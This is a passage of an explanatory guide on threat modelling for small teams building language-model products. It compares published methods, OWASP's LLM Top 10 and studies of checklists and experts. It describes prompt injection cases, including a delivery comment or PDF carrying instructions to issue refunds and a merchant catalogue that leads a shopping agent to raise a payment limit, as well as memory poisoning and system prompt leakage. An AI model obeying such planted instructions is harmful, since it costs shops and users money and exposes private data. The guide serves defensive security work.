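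The furniture shop's diagram leaves out a third party, the payment company that returns customers' money. Flow 8 stops at an entry in the order database. Adding the company, with one flow in each direction, brings the total to 77 pairs. Outside software can fail without any attack on the model. Moia and colleagues mention that a problem in open-source software that ChatGPT depended on exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details. A small team cannot draw every library it uses, but it can list all the outside addresses its server contacts, which are usually in the configuration, and check that each one appears in the diagram.

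### Whether the drawing helps

Researchers have tested whether a diagram helps people understand a system and whether it helps them judge if a threat is real.

The evidence favours data flow diagrams as an aid to understanding software. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) gave 24 master's students the source code of two open-source applications, each made up of many small services. The students answered six questions about each application, such as whether certain connections were encrypted and which service handled authorisation. Each student had a data flow diagram for one application but not the other. The two sessions were a week apart, and half the students had the diagram in the first.

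Students scored 6.75 out of 9 on average with the diagram and 4.79 without it, a 41 per cent improvement that is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0025). They took about the same time, 35 minutes with the diagram and 34 without. The diagram helped most when students had to list which other services a given service connected to, where the average score doubled. It made almost no difference to finding the service that handled authorisation, which was obvious from its name. It also didn't help students point to the code that proved their answers. They scored 2.71 out of 9 on this with the diagram and 3.08 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

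These diagrams were unusually good. A tool had generated them from the code, with notes on ports, encryption and login, so they contained some of the answers. A hand-drawn sketch would contain less and might contain mistakes. The students were also reading strangers' code. A small team knows its own product, so it would probably gain less from a diagram, except on the parts that a colleague wrote. Still, the result mildly supports annotating diagrams, since much of what helped the students was in the annotations.

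Diagrams have helped much less with judging whether threats are real. *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked 98 students in two countries to separate real threats from invented ones. The students had a sequence diagram, which shows the messages between components in order of time, and the experiment tested whether adding a data flow diagram helped. Students thought it was useful, but it had no significant effect on their performance. *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Mbaka, 2025), a talk on the same research, reported that performance with and without the data flow diagram was statistically equivalent, which is a stronger result than finding no significant difference.

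The sequence diagram may already have given the students what they needed. An earlier pilot by Mbaka and Tuma (2024), *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, avoided this problem because some of its 41 students had only a written description of the system. Each student judged 20 threats, half of them invented. Among students working without a language model's advice, those with a diagram recognised 6.0 of the 10 real threats on average, and those without one recognised 7.4. The groups were small, and Mbaka and Tuma concluded only that the diagram made no clear difference. The larger study that followed, which Mbaka's talk also covers, again found no benefit from extra material.

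The two sets of results are compatible. Schneider and colleagues asked about facts scattered through a large body of code, which a diagram collects in one place. In the other experiments, someone had already found the threats and written each one up with its assumptions and the components it affected, so a diagram had little to add. None of these experiments tested whether a diagram helps people find threats themselves, and none of the systems contained a language model. The furniture shop's team can therefore expect the drawing to help it agree on what the product consists of, but when it judges the threats, it should put its effort into describing each one clearly.

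## Finding threats: three methods tried at a small company

Once a team has a drawing, it still has to work out a list of threats from it. STRIDE is one way to do this, but its categories are older than language model products, and several researchers have published methods meant for AI. The closest thing to a direct test of these methods at a small company is a July 2026 study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, the source of the 46-element diagram mentioned earlier. They applied three methods to a real product, counted which kinds of threat came up, and asked the company's developers what they thought of the results.

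### Choosing the methods

In June 2025 they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 337 papers. They wanted English-language work from established software engineering or security venues that analysed a system's architecture and considered threats to generative AI. They kept 137 after reading the titles and abstracts, and eight after reading the full texts.

Four of the eight dealt with older kinds of machine learning. The other four dealt with generative AI, and two of those described the same tool, ThreatFinderAI. That left three methods, and the study used them all. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues had wanted methods already tried in a case study, but they relaxed this condition because only two qualified.

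### The AI-as-a-Service framework

Researchers at the telecoms company Ericsson wrote *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024) for future 6G networks, whose operators expect to offer AI to customers as a service. The analyst draws a data flow diagram and sorts its contents into four groups of assets: data, models, processes, and the environment they run in. For each group, the framework lists STRIDE threats and possible controls, and the analyst decides which apply.

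The lists also include attacks from machine learning research. In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries. In membership inference, the attacker uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. Model poisoning means tampering with the model itself, and evasion means crafting an input so that the model mishandles it. A network operator that owns its models has good reason to worry about all of these, but the furniture shop has less, because it uses a provider's model and the provider would bear the loss if someone stole it.

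### ADMIn

*ADMIn*, by Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, gives the team a ready-made diagram of how developers build AI software. The name is short for attacks on dataset, model and input. The diagram has ten processes, from gathering requirements through preparing data and training the model to acting on its predictions. The team deletes the processes it did not carry out and adds any that are missing. It then checks each process in the edited diagram against nine types of attack: two on data, three on the model and four on its inputs, including prompt injection. Finally, the team can sort the results into STRIDE categories.

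The furniture shop did not prepare or label training data, or train, tune or evaluate a model, so it would delete six of the ten processes. Nearly everything the team built, including the tool runner and the article search, would have to fit under making a prediction and acting on it. The team could add processes, but none of the nine types of attack is about what the model has permission to do.

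Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues classed ADMIn as a method for generative AI. Kumar and colleagues had tried it with the developers of two image programs, one that identifies New Zealand's plants and animals from a photo and one that spots potholes. Neither program takes a text prompt, so Kumar's team set prompt injection aside. The 2026 study may well be the first to use the prompt injection part of ADMIn on a real product.

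### ThreatFinderAI

Only this method comes with software, which von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, describe in seven steps:

1. The user names the most important asset and the property to protect, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
2. The user draws the system in a diagram editor with 72 symbols for the parts of an AI system.
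3. The tool reads the labels attached to the symbols and lists the assets.
4. It looks up known attacks on each asset in a graph built from three catalogues: one from ENISA, which is the EU's cybersecurity agency, the OWASP AI Exchange, and MITRE ATLAS.
5. The user goes through the attacks and keeps those that apply.
6. The tool lists controls from the same catalogues.
7. If the company wants figures, the user estimates how often each threat might occur and what it would cost, and the tool simulates the losses.

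The tool's developers ran a test with encouraging results for small teams. Four experts in security and data science found 44 threats in a platform for sharing clinical data. Seven people with no cybersecurity knowledge then watched a video tutorial and analysed the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist, had identified all the relevant threats. But the tool's graph held 96 threats, including all 44 the experts found, so the participants only had to recognise the right ones. Accepting the whole list would have given perfect recall and a precision of 46 per cent (44/96, if the experts' threats were the only valid ones).

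In a second trial, a cloud architect planned a system in which a hosted language model would draft objection letters for a legal advisory company. Beforehand, the researchers and a domain expert chose customer data as the key asset and its confidentiality as the goal. The tool suggested six threats to that data. Excluding those that arise during model development left three: private data leaking through the prompt, private data appearing in the output, and theft from the customer database. Prompt injection was not among the three, although the model would read case files from an outside company. The eSTRIDE experiment suggested that starting with the most valuable asset may help a team find the important threats, but filtering the list this way can miss an attack that reaches the asset indirectly.

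### What the methods found

The company's product turns customers' emails, some with PDF attachments, into market reports tailored to each customer. It runs on Microsoft's Power Platform and uses OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft. The diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues analysed only the 15 of 46 elements closest to the language model. These were four processes (reading PDFs, handling validated emails, preparing customer records and writing reports) and the 11 flows into and out of them. They then matched the threats from each method to the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications.

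The numbers in the table show at how many of the 15 elements each method raised a threat in that category.

| OWASP category (2025) | What goes wrong | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input text changes what the model does | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The product reveals private data | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A model or library from outside is faulty or malicious | 0 | 0 | 0 |
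| Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or model behind the answers | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the output without checking it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more power than its task needs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | Outsiders learn the standing instructions and any secrets in them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers exploit the numerical index used to search documents | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
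| Misinformation | People rely on false output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests exhaust the service or the budget | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Categories covered** | | **3 of 9** | **4 of 9** | **4 of 9** |

ThreatFinderAI flagged the most places in the diagram, with 21 entries in the table against 18 for ADMIn and 15 for the AI-as-a-Service framework, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues credit it with the broadest support. But it covered the same four categories as ADMIn, and a team that used all three methods would have covered only those four. All three missed supply chain vulnerabilities, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage and misinformation.

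The AI-as-a-Service framework's score depends on a judgement call. The researchers left a category blank when the match was unclear, and they left prompt injection blank for this framework. But the framework lists evasion, which they describe as manipulating outside input to alter the model's behaviour or bypass the intended processing. That is very close to prompt injection, and with looser matching the framework would also score 4.

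These scores are also much cruder than recall, because one threat is enough to cover a category that can contain dozens. The researchers did not attack the product, so we don't know whether it had real flaws in the five missed categories. For instance, excessive agency may hardly matter if the model that writes the reports has no tools.

A more basic problem with this measure is that a team that skipped all three methods and read the OWASP list would by definition have covered all nine categories. A method can still add something by showing where in the product each threat applies, but in this study the placement was often not very informative. For example, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI both attached prompt injection to all four processes.

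### Why the methods miss what the team controls

The four covered categories could affect almost any model: harmful text or data goes in, private data comes out, or somebody overloads it. The five missed ones depend more on how an application uses the model. Improper output handling is a fault in the code that receives the model's answer. Excessive agency comes from decisions about the model's tools and permissions. A leaked system prompt does most harm if a developer put a password or a security rule in it. The other two depend on which provider and libraries the team chooses, and on whether it has anyone check an answer before acting on it.

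Suppose a customer of the email product sends a PDF with hidden instructions. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI would both have flagged the company's PDF reader as open to prompt injection, a weakness the company cannot remove. The damage depends on whether later steps trust the extracted text, what else the model can reach, and whether a person reads the report before it goes out. The company can change all of these, but none of the three methods identified them.

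The origins of the methods explain much of this. Researchers had spent years studying attacks on models, so the first catalogues listed those attacks. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compared the assumptions behind six well-studied attacks with how companies actually use AI. It found that attackers often have much less access to training data and models than the research assumes. The mismatch is greater for a small application team, because it has no training data of its own to attack.

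ThreatFinderAI is a partial exception because its users can include prompts and hosted models in their diagrams. But its symbols come from a 2021 ENISA report on securing machine learning algorithms, and von der Assen and colleagues advise users to include the collection of training data even when a provider collected it for a pre-trained model. The furniture shop would then be drawing a process it can't see or change.

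Some newer work on language models still has this problem. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025) builds a threat model from 45 sources and groups the attacks under seven assets. The assets include training data, the model's parameters and its development process, but not the tools or permissions that an application gives the model.

Other researchers separate a team's own decisions from the provider's. Moia and colleagues treat building a model, adapting one and integrating one into an application as different cases with different threats. In *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), the analyst considers the powers an attacker could gain inside the product separately from those that come with a model somebody else built. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) has an application layer for business logic, plugins and the handling of input and output, which gives improper output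 handling an obvious place. (An older method with the same name was one of the eight that the 2025 search found.)

The limited scope of the 2026 study probably explains some of the misses too. Improper output handling happens in the process that receives the output, and the analysis often stopped at the data flow leading to that process.

The three notes suggested for the furniture shop's diagram would fill part of the gap. Writing down what the model can do helps a team spot the risk of excessive agency, and writing down where its output goes helps them spot improper output handling. The notes give little help with supply chain vulnerabilities, misinformation or a leaked system prompt, so the team would still need a list for those.

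### What the developers thought

Seven members of the company's development team read a report that described the methods, the threats each had produced and how those threats matched OWASP's categories. They then rated every method on seven criteria, such as whether it had identified important threats and how much effort regular use would take.

ThreatFinderAI ranked first on all seven criteria. The AI-as-a-Service framework beat ADMIn on finding important threats, raising threats the team would otherwise have missed, offering clear controls and fitting into existing work. All three methods did worst on threats that arise from how people use the system, which is consistent with the missing categories.

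Developers' opinions of a method, however, are an unreliable guide to its coverage. Asked which threats were most valuable, the developers consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information. By the researchers' count, the AI-as-a-Service framework missed prompt injection and ADMIn flagged it at every process, yet the developers rated the framework more effective than ADMIn. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest this was because the framework described threats in more detail and because ADMIn focused on attacks on models, which this company does not build.

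One developer called prompt injection an eye-opener and wrote of data leaking through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The team was building a product that feeds strangers' emails and attachments to a language model. A method that covers four of nine categories can still be a large improvement for such a team, though they might have learned the same things faster from a short list of known threats.

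To adopt any of the methods, the developers wanted templates or checklists and a short training session on drawing system diagrams and on threats to generative AI. They also wanted the results entered in their ticket system, with a named person responsible for each. Most of these requests are about fitting threat modelling into routine work, so a better method of analysis would not meet them.

The study gives little evidence of how the developers would have fared by themselves, because the researchers did the analysis and the developers only read about it. The developers' ratings of effort are guesses about methods they had not used, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues treat the whole survey as a record of first impressions. Three of the researchers work at Creatum, a German company that presumably supplied the product, so the seven may also have viewed the exercise more favourably than most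 teams would. The study covered only one product at one company. Its coverage scores are probably higher than a team without security specialists would achieve, since such a team would struggle to apply the methods as thoroughly as researchers who study threat modelling for a living.

### Methods for agents

An agent is a system in which a model chooses its own steps and calls tools to carry them out. The furniture shop's assistant is a simple agent. The three methods missed excessive agency, so a team whose product is an agent might expect a method designed for agents to do better.

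The best known is MAESTRO, which Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The search by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues covered only established academic venues, so it would not have picked up a blog post. MAESTRO divides an agent into seven layers:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks, which hold the logic for planning and calling tools
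4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability, meaning monitoring
6. security and compliance
7. the agent ecosystem, where the agent meets people and other agents

The analyst places each part of the system in a layer and looks for threats there, including ones that involve several layers. The furniture shop's tool runner would go under agent frameworks, so the team would have a reason to ask what the model can do with it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026) expands the seven layers to ten, in three groups, which makes the analysis more thorough but longer.

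OWASP has also published a guide to threats against agents, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* (2025). It describes, among other dangers, an agent that makes something up, saves it to memory and passes it on to other agents. The furniture shop has a small version of this problem, because the assistant's saved reasons for refunds reappear in later prompts. Tech Jacks Solutions counts 15 threats in OWASP's work on agents and 39 in MAESTRO. *ASTRIDE* (2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds a seventh for attacks specific to agents, so a team that already knows STRIDE could learn it quickly.

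Few tests of these methods exist, and in those the researchers tested their own analyses. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) applied MAESTRO to an agent they had built to monitor a computer network, then confirmed two of the threats by attacking it. Replaying old network traffic overloaded the agent, and altering its log of past events corrupted the memory it relied on. MAESTRO can therefore help find threats that work as real attacks, but the test didn't include STRIDE, so it doesn't show whether STRIDE would have helped find the same two. Both are fairly ordinary cases of denial of service and tampering.

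In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) compared MAESTRO with STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to generate STRIDE threats. They applied both to a Google protocol that lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf, with digital signatures to prove what the user approved. They first listed 48 threats using MAESTRO. They then gave STRIDE-GPT descriptions of five ways to deploy the protocol, and it produced 124 threats.

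The STRIDE-GPT threats fully matched 19 of the 48 threats on the researchers' list and partly matched another 13, two thirds in all. Two outside specialists, each with five years in cybersecurity, agreed that the remaining 16 were valid and separate threats. STRIDE-GPT did worst on accountability threats, such as missing records of who approved what, and missed 4 of those 7. None of its 124 threats was missing from the researchers' list.

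Aviv and colleagues also built working attacks for the eight threats they rated highest. In one, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for at most 50 dollars. A dishonest merchant writes in its catalogue that the purchase may need a limit of up to 80 dollars, and a change to the agent's instructions has made it more willing to accept such explanations. The user approves the higher limit because of what the agent tells them, and the merchant charges 80 dollars with valid signatures.

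The comparison favours MAESTRO, but it does not show whether the method or the extra effort made the difference. The researchers had divided the protocol into five phases and five architectures and worked out what attackers could reach in each, while STRIDE-GPT had one automated run per architecture. They could easily have found most of the 48 threats by studying the protocol that closely with STRIDE. The result can also be read as fairly encouraging for STRIDE, the older method, since a quick analysis without any agent-specific categories at least partly matched two thirds of the threats in a complicated agent system.

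Aviv and colleagues also considered ASTRIDE and STRIDE-AI for the comparison, but found no public materials that would let them reproduce either analysis. No published test seems to have had developers without security training use MAESTRO or OWASP's agent guide. MAESTRO's author doesn't describe it as widely used. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) wrote that companies were already running agents in production without threat models for them.

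## Skills, checklists and experts

Researchers with expert knowledge of attacks applied most of the threat modelling methods for AI products. A small application team usually knows its own product very well but much less about how to attack it. A checklist is the cheapest way to fill that gap and an expert's time is the most expensive, so a team needs to know how much of an expert's work a checklist can replace.

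### What developers and security staff know

For *Software security in practice*, Assal, Morkonda and colleagues (2025) interviewed professional developers about how they learn security. During the early analysis, they noticed that developers who had the necessary knowledge did not always use it, so they also studied motivation. They concluded that motivation achieves little without knowledge, and that knowing more about security changes how much people care about it. The developers preferred to learn in context, while working on their own software. Developers who threat model their own product learn in this way.

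In earlier research reviewed by Assal and colleagues, Votipka and colleagues found that a lack of security knowledge was a main source of vulnerabilities, however experienced the developers were. Developers who had heard of a security concept did not necessarily know how to apply it. Lopez and colleagues were more optimistic, and thought that developers have the basics but too little control over their work to build on them. Lack of control should matter less in a five-person company, where people can largely decide how to spend an afternoon, but lack of security knowledge matters as much there as anywhere else.

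Assal and colleagues also use a psychological theory that distinguishes three ways of lacking motivation. People may feel unable to do a task, see no value in it (or think it is somebody else's job), or actively resist it, for example because a security tool would disrupt how they work. A checklist mostly helps people who feel unable, and does little for a founder who thinks the time would be better spent on the launch.

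Security staff also tend to expect a fix for prompt injection as complete as the one for SQL injection, a mistake that David C's article corrects. A consultant with ten years of web application experience may recommend filtering the input and consider the problem solved. Developers who build on a model have probably watched it ignore their instructions many times, so they are less likely to believe in a complete fix. But they may see this behaviour as a quality problem and never ask what an attacker could do with it.

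### A catalogue against an expert

The most direct test of whether a catalogue can replace an expert comes from air traffic control. Researchers ran two experiments on the remotely operated tower, in which controllers guide aircraft at an airport from a distant centre, using cameras and sensors instead of windows. The researchers had already listed what needed protecting, and participants had to find the threats and choose security controls.

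Independent industry experts marked the results from 1 to 5. Work earned a 2 if the threats or controls were not specific to the remote tower, a 4 if they were, and a 5 if the threats were also significant and the controls effective. Labunets, whose doctoral thesis describes the design, explains that the researchers did not simply count threats because anyone with a catalogue could copy out as many entries as they liked, relevant or not.

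The participants used one of two catalogues. The European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol wrote one for its own field, with 32 threats and 51 controls in 155 pages. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security wrote the other for computer systems in general, with 621 threats and 1,444 controls in about 2,500 pages.

In the first experiment, 18 master's students with almost no knowledge of air traffic worked in pairs, five pairs with the specific catalogue and four with the general one. *Which security catalogue is better for novices?* (2016) reports no difference in the quality of the two groups' work, though the students found the specific catalogue more useful. One pair did poorly, and about two thirds did fairly well or well. Nine pairs are too few to detect any but a large difference. The students with the general catalogue also had an index of about 55 pages, which may be why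 the catalogue's size did so little harm.

Their preference for the specific catalogue is weak evidence that it was better. In two other experiments where Labunets compared methods, how useful participants found a method was not consistently related to the number or quality of the threats they identified.

Fifteen professionals from Italian air traffic companies then did the task individually. Five with some security knowledge worked without a catalogue. The other ten, four with security knowledge and six without, each had one of the two catalogues.

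### One experiment, four conclusions

Researchers have described the outcome of that second experiment in four ways. De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls*, reported that non-experts with catalogues identified threats and controls of the same quality as security experts without them. Gadyatskaya, Labunets and Paci, in *Towards Empirical Evaluation of Automated Risk Assessment Methods*, cited that paper as showing that the non-experts had done better than the experts, although two of the three had worked on it. Labunets's thesis describes the two groups' results as being of "almost the same quality". In 2023 the group published a fuller analysis and called the comparison inconclusive.

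These are almost certainly four accounts of the same data, because the scenario, method and groups match. The 2023 account is the latest and most cautious, and two kinds of test support its caution. A difference test checks whether the gap between two groups is too large to be chance. An equivalence test checks whether the gap is reliably small, which the researchers defined as less than 0.7 marks on the five-mark scale. When they compared the six non-experts with the five experts who had no catalogue, the tests showed neither a difference nor equivalence. With only eleven people, a test can easily miss a real difference, so this result does not mean that the groups were equally good.

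The earlier papers may also have grouped the participants differently. In the thesis, Labunets describes "most" of the catalogue users as having little or no security knowledge. If the 2015 comparison counted all ten as non-experts, the four who knew about security would have raised the group's marks.

The four security experts with a catalogue scored higher than the five without one, both on threats (p = 0.02) and on controls (p = 0.03). There are only 126 ways to divide nine people into groups of four and five, so the smallest p-value that a two-sided test can give here is about 0.016 (2/126). The reported values are close to that, so the two groups' scores can hardly have overlapped. Nine people are still very few, and one or two unusually able people among the four would have raised that group's scores. But the experiment supports giving experts a checklist much more strongly than it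 supports replacing them with one.

Neither experiment shows how much a catalogue improves a beginner's work, because every student and every professional without security knowledge had one. A comparison of beginners with and without a catalogue would matter most to a small team.

Labunets reviews several studies of written-down expertise in software, with mixed results. In one, a catalogue of requirements that teams tend to forget led to significantly better results only when people combined it with a systematic method, and the method alone did not do as well. Other researchers found that a well-known collection of design patterns did not help novices learn to design, and that security patterns did not make designs more secure. For threat modelling, this suggests working through a list and a drawing together.

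### How people use a list

Before the experiments, the researchers interviewed 20 air traffic practitioners in four groups of five. They averaged 17.5 years of work experience, including seven in risk assessment. The senior experts wanted to think first and then check the catalogue for anything they had missed. They also valued it as a common vocabulary. Beginners open it first because they have little else to start from.

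After the second experiment, participants described drawbacks of starting from the catalogue. One person working without a catalogue watched people nearby get lost in the long one and keep returning with the same two or three items. Security experts complained that the entries in both catalogues were generic. Users of the specific catalogue liked its links from threats to controls, and one called finding the controls "really a mechanical task" once the threat was known. That saves time, but a team that chooses controls this way can easily miss that one does not fit its product.

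Much of a checklist's benefit may come from the reminder to think about security at all. Assal and colleagues cite two relevant studies. In the organisations that Braz and Bacchelli examined, developers largely ignored security when they reviewed one another's code, and Braz and colleagues suggested that simply prompting reviewers to focus on security can help them detect more vulnerabilities. If the reminder provides much of the benefit, the contents of the list matter less, which would fit the students' similar marks with 32 threats and with 621. However, a reminder can only help people recall or work out threats they could recognise. Someone who has never heard of indirect prompt injection will probably not think of it just because a colleague asks them to consider security.

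### Specialists and novices in the motor industry

Tuma and colleagues' comparison of STRIDE and eSTRIDE also shows what security knowledge adds. One of the two organisations studied makes trucks and buses, has over 100,000 employees and analyses threats routinely. Six of its seven participants had security training or considered themselves experts, although five had never taken part in a threat analysis session. The other organisation, which is younger and smaller, tests self-driving technology. Seven of its eight participants called themselves security novices, and the eighth reported no security background.

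The truck maker's teams analysed a way to update a vehicle's software from a phone. The novices analysed a rig that tests driving software with simulated sensor data, and they had five hours of training, compared with three for the specialists. Each column in the table represents one team.

| | Specialists, STRIDE | Specialists, eSTRIDE | Novices, STRIDE | Novices, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
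| Time | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |
| Valid threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong threats | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Precision | 44% | 100% | 77% | 70% |
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |

The novices found about six valid threats per team hour, twice as many as the specialists, partly because they spent less time debating whether each attack was feasible. The specialists sometimes got stuck on feasibility, but they also used it to discard threats inside the system's trust boundaries, which the novices may not have been able to judge. The two groups analysed different systems, so we cannot tell from the counts which group was better.

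The specialist team had the lowest precision in the table, but 13 of its 15 wrong threats were wrong only because the write-up was too thin to assess. Without those, its precision would be 86 per cent (12/14). The novices' mistakes were also mostly harmless, since 18 of their 26 wrong threats were duplicates, which any careful team member can delete. Without the duplicates, the novices' precision would rise to 87 per cent with STRIDE and 94 per cent with eSTRIDE.

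Ranking the threats went much worse. The two STRIDE teams gave every threat a priority, and the researchers compared these with their own assessment. The specialists agreed with it 73 per cent of the time, and most of their errors were serious threats that they rated as medium. The novices agreed only 32 per cent of the time, and in half of all cases they set the priority too high. A team that rates too many threats as urgent can't tell which to fix first and may spend its time on the wrong ones.

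The novices also reported no elevation of privilege threats. Tuma and colleagues find this understandable, because such threats are technical and are often a step towards another attack. The omission would be serious for the furniture shop, because a customer talking the assistant into a refund is an elevation of privilege threat.

The specialists' lists were also incomplete, despite their security knowledge. Their two teams found 19 valid threats in total but only six in common, so each team missed about a third of the total. The eSTRIDE team had considered a few of the threats it missed and judged them infeasible. The researchers did not count threats that both teams missed, so true recall was probably lower.

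The choice of method affected how many high-priority threats the teams found more than expertise did. The two novice teams found 17 different ones, with the eSTRIDE team finding 15 and the STRIDE team six. Among the specialists, the eSTRIDE team found all eight known high-priority threats and the STRIDE team found four. Some of the researchers had invented eSTRIDE, and they also marked the reports and set the priorities, though they discussed doubtful cases with the companies' own people. Even so, deciding first what matters most seems to be an easy way to replace some of an expert's judgement. Many of the serious threats were at trust boundaries, so Tuma and colleagues also suggest starting at the edge of the system and working inwards.

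### The list most teams will meet

A team building on a language model is most likely to come across the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes several such lists. OWASP (2026) says that hundreds of experts developed the new edition, which came out in August and explains each risk, with attack scenarios and mitigations. The table shows the ten entries, as listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, with their places in the 2025 edition and an example of each from the furniture shop.

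| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | In the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A delivery comment tells the assistant to issue a refund |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A reply contains another customer's address |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The refund tool accepts any amount on any order |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | 3 | An update to a library on the server contains malicious code |
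| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone with a stolen password puts false refund terms in a help article |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | A script sends long emails until the model budget runs out |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant promises a delivery date that it made up |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | A customer gets the assistant to reveal a staff discount code in its instructions |
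| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | A planted passage turns up in every search of the help articles |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The log viewer runs code contained in a reply |

Excessive agency rose three places to third, which SC Media links to the growing use of agents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the first entry now also covers cross-modal attacks, such as instructions hidden in a picture, and injected text that persists in a system's memory.

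OWASP had previously relied on the judgement of practitioners. For the 2026 edition it also analysed real incidents, and Invicti reports that the practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. OWASP refers to thousands of incidents in its summary. ReversingLabs gives the total as 7,714, of which OWASP could classify 6,639, or 86 per cent. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI.

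ReversingLabs explains that giving incident data a one-quarter weight is enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incidents are far apart, but not enough for imperfect data to rewrite the list. Misinformation, for example, rose two places because it ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the vote and the incidents corresponded closely for sensitive information disclosure.

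Prompt injection had the largest gap in the other direction, since incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP cannot have just taken a weighted average of the two ranks. An entry ranked first in the vote and eleventh by incidents would score 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11), behind an entry ranked second in both, which would score 2. Prompt injection must therefore have won the vote by a wide margin, or the scoring worked differently.

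Whether prompt injection deserves first place depends on which incidents get recorded. OWASP says incidents are rare because so many people work to prevent them, but there are other possible explanations. A vulnerability database mainly records flaws in software that many organisations install, so a manipulated refund at one shop would rarely appear there. An incident may also be recorded by its outcome. If an injected instruction makes an assistant reveal an address, the person classifying the report could reasonably file it under sensitive information disclosure and never learn how the attacker did it.

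Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, sees the vote as a measure of what practitioners worry about and the incidents as a measure of what has actually caused harm. A small team needs both, but it should be more careful about drawing conclusions from the incidents, because the record probably contains few products like its own. The strongest lesson from the incidents is about misinformation. A product can invent a delivery date without any attacker being involved, and the error fits none of the STRIDE categories, so a team that only asks how someone could attack the product may never discuss it.

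### What a list leaves out

The furniture shop's assistant answers emails, and an email's sender address is easy to forge. A stranger could write in a customer's name and ask what she ordered and where it is going. The stranger would not need to trick the language model, because the assistant would reply as it would to the real customer. STRIDE covers the cause under spoofing, while the nearest of the ten entries, sensitive information disclosure, describes only the result.

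A product built on a language model is still mostly ordinary software. Most of the known flaws in the banking application that Adamov and colleagues tested were outside its AI feature, and a team that checked only the ten entries on the OWASP list would be looking in the wrong place for them. The list is not meant to cover the rest of the product, but a team that has worked through it can easily feel that its threat modelling is complete.

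A list also doesn't show where in a product each threat can occur. The furniture shop's team may read "prompt injection", think of a hostile email, agree that the threat applies and look no further, although delivery comments, help articles and saved refund reasons can all carry the same attack. And a list presents threats one at a time, while the worst outcomes often combine several. The delivery comment in the first row of the table costs the shop money only because the refund tool in the third row has no limit.

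The air traffic marking scheme suggests that a list works better when the team adapts each entry to its own product, since threats that were not specific to the scenario earned only a 2. The furniture shop's team could apply each of the ten entries to each of its three processes, and write one sentence about who would do what, and where. When the teams at the truck maker were working well, they analysed a threat thoroughly in about five minutes, so the 30 combinations might take two and a half hours. The team should then go through the rest of the drawing with STRIDE, since the spoofed email would not come up otherwise.

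### Where an expert's hours add most

Tuma and colleagues suggest that organisations, particularly smaller ones, could have their own staff do the analysis and hire an expert only to validate the results, which costs far less than having the expert do everything. In their data, the novices' two lists contained 52 and 46 threats. At five minutes per threat, an expert would need roughly four hours to check either list. If the team removed duplicates first, the lists would contain 46 and 34 threats, and the shorter one would take less than three hours.

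Many small companies can afford that, but the expert's hours are better spent looking for missing threats than validating the team's list. Reading the list lets an expert strike out wrong threats, which beginners are already fairly good at avoiding, but it doesn't show what the team left out, so the expert should start from the drawing. The furniture shop could ask an expert to spend the first hour going through its drawing and the three notes about the model, and writing down the handful of attacks they would try, before looking at the team's list. Any attack the team missed is likely to be more useful than a dozen corrections. Elevation of privilege deserves particular attention because the novices reported no threats of that kind.

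The expert's second job is to rank the threats, the task on which the novices were furthest from the researchers' assessment. This takes less time than validating every threat, since the team needs to know only which five or six to deal with first. The team has to take part, because the expert knows how attacks usually go but may not know that a refund over 500 euros is rare or that the help articles have one author. The air traffic researchers did not test security experts from outside the field, because their interviews suggested that people need to know the field to give usable advice.

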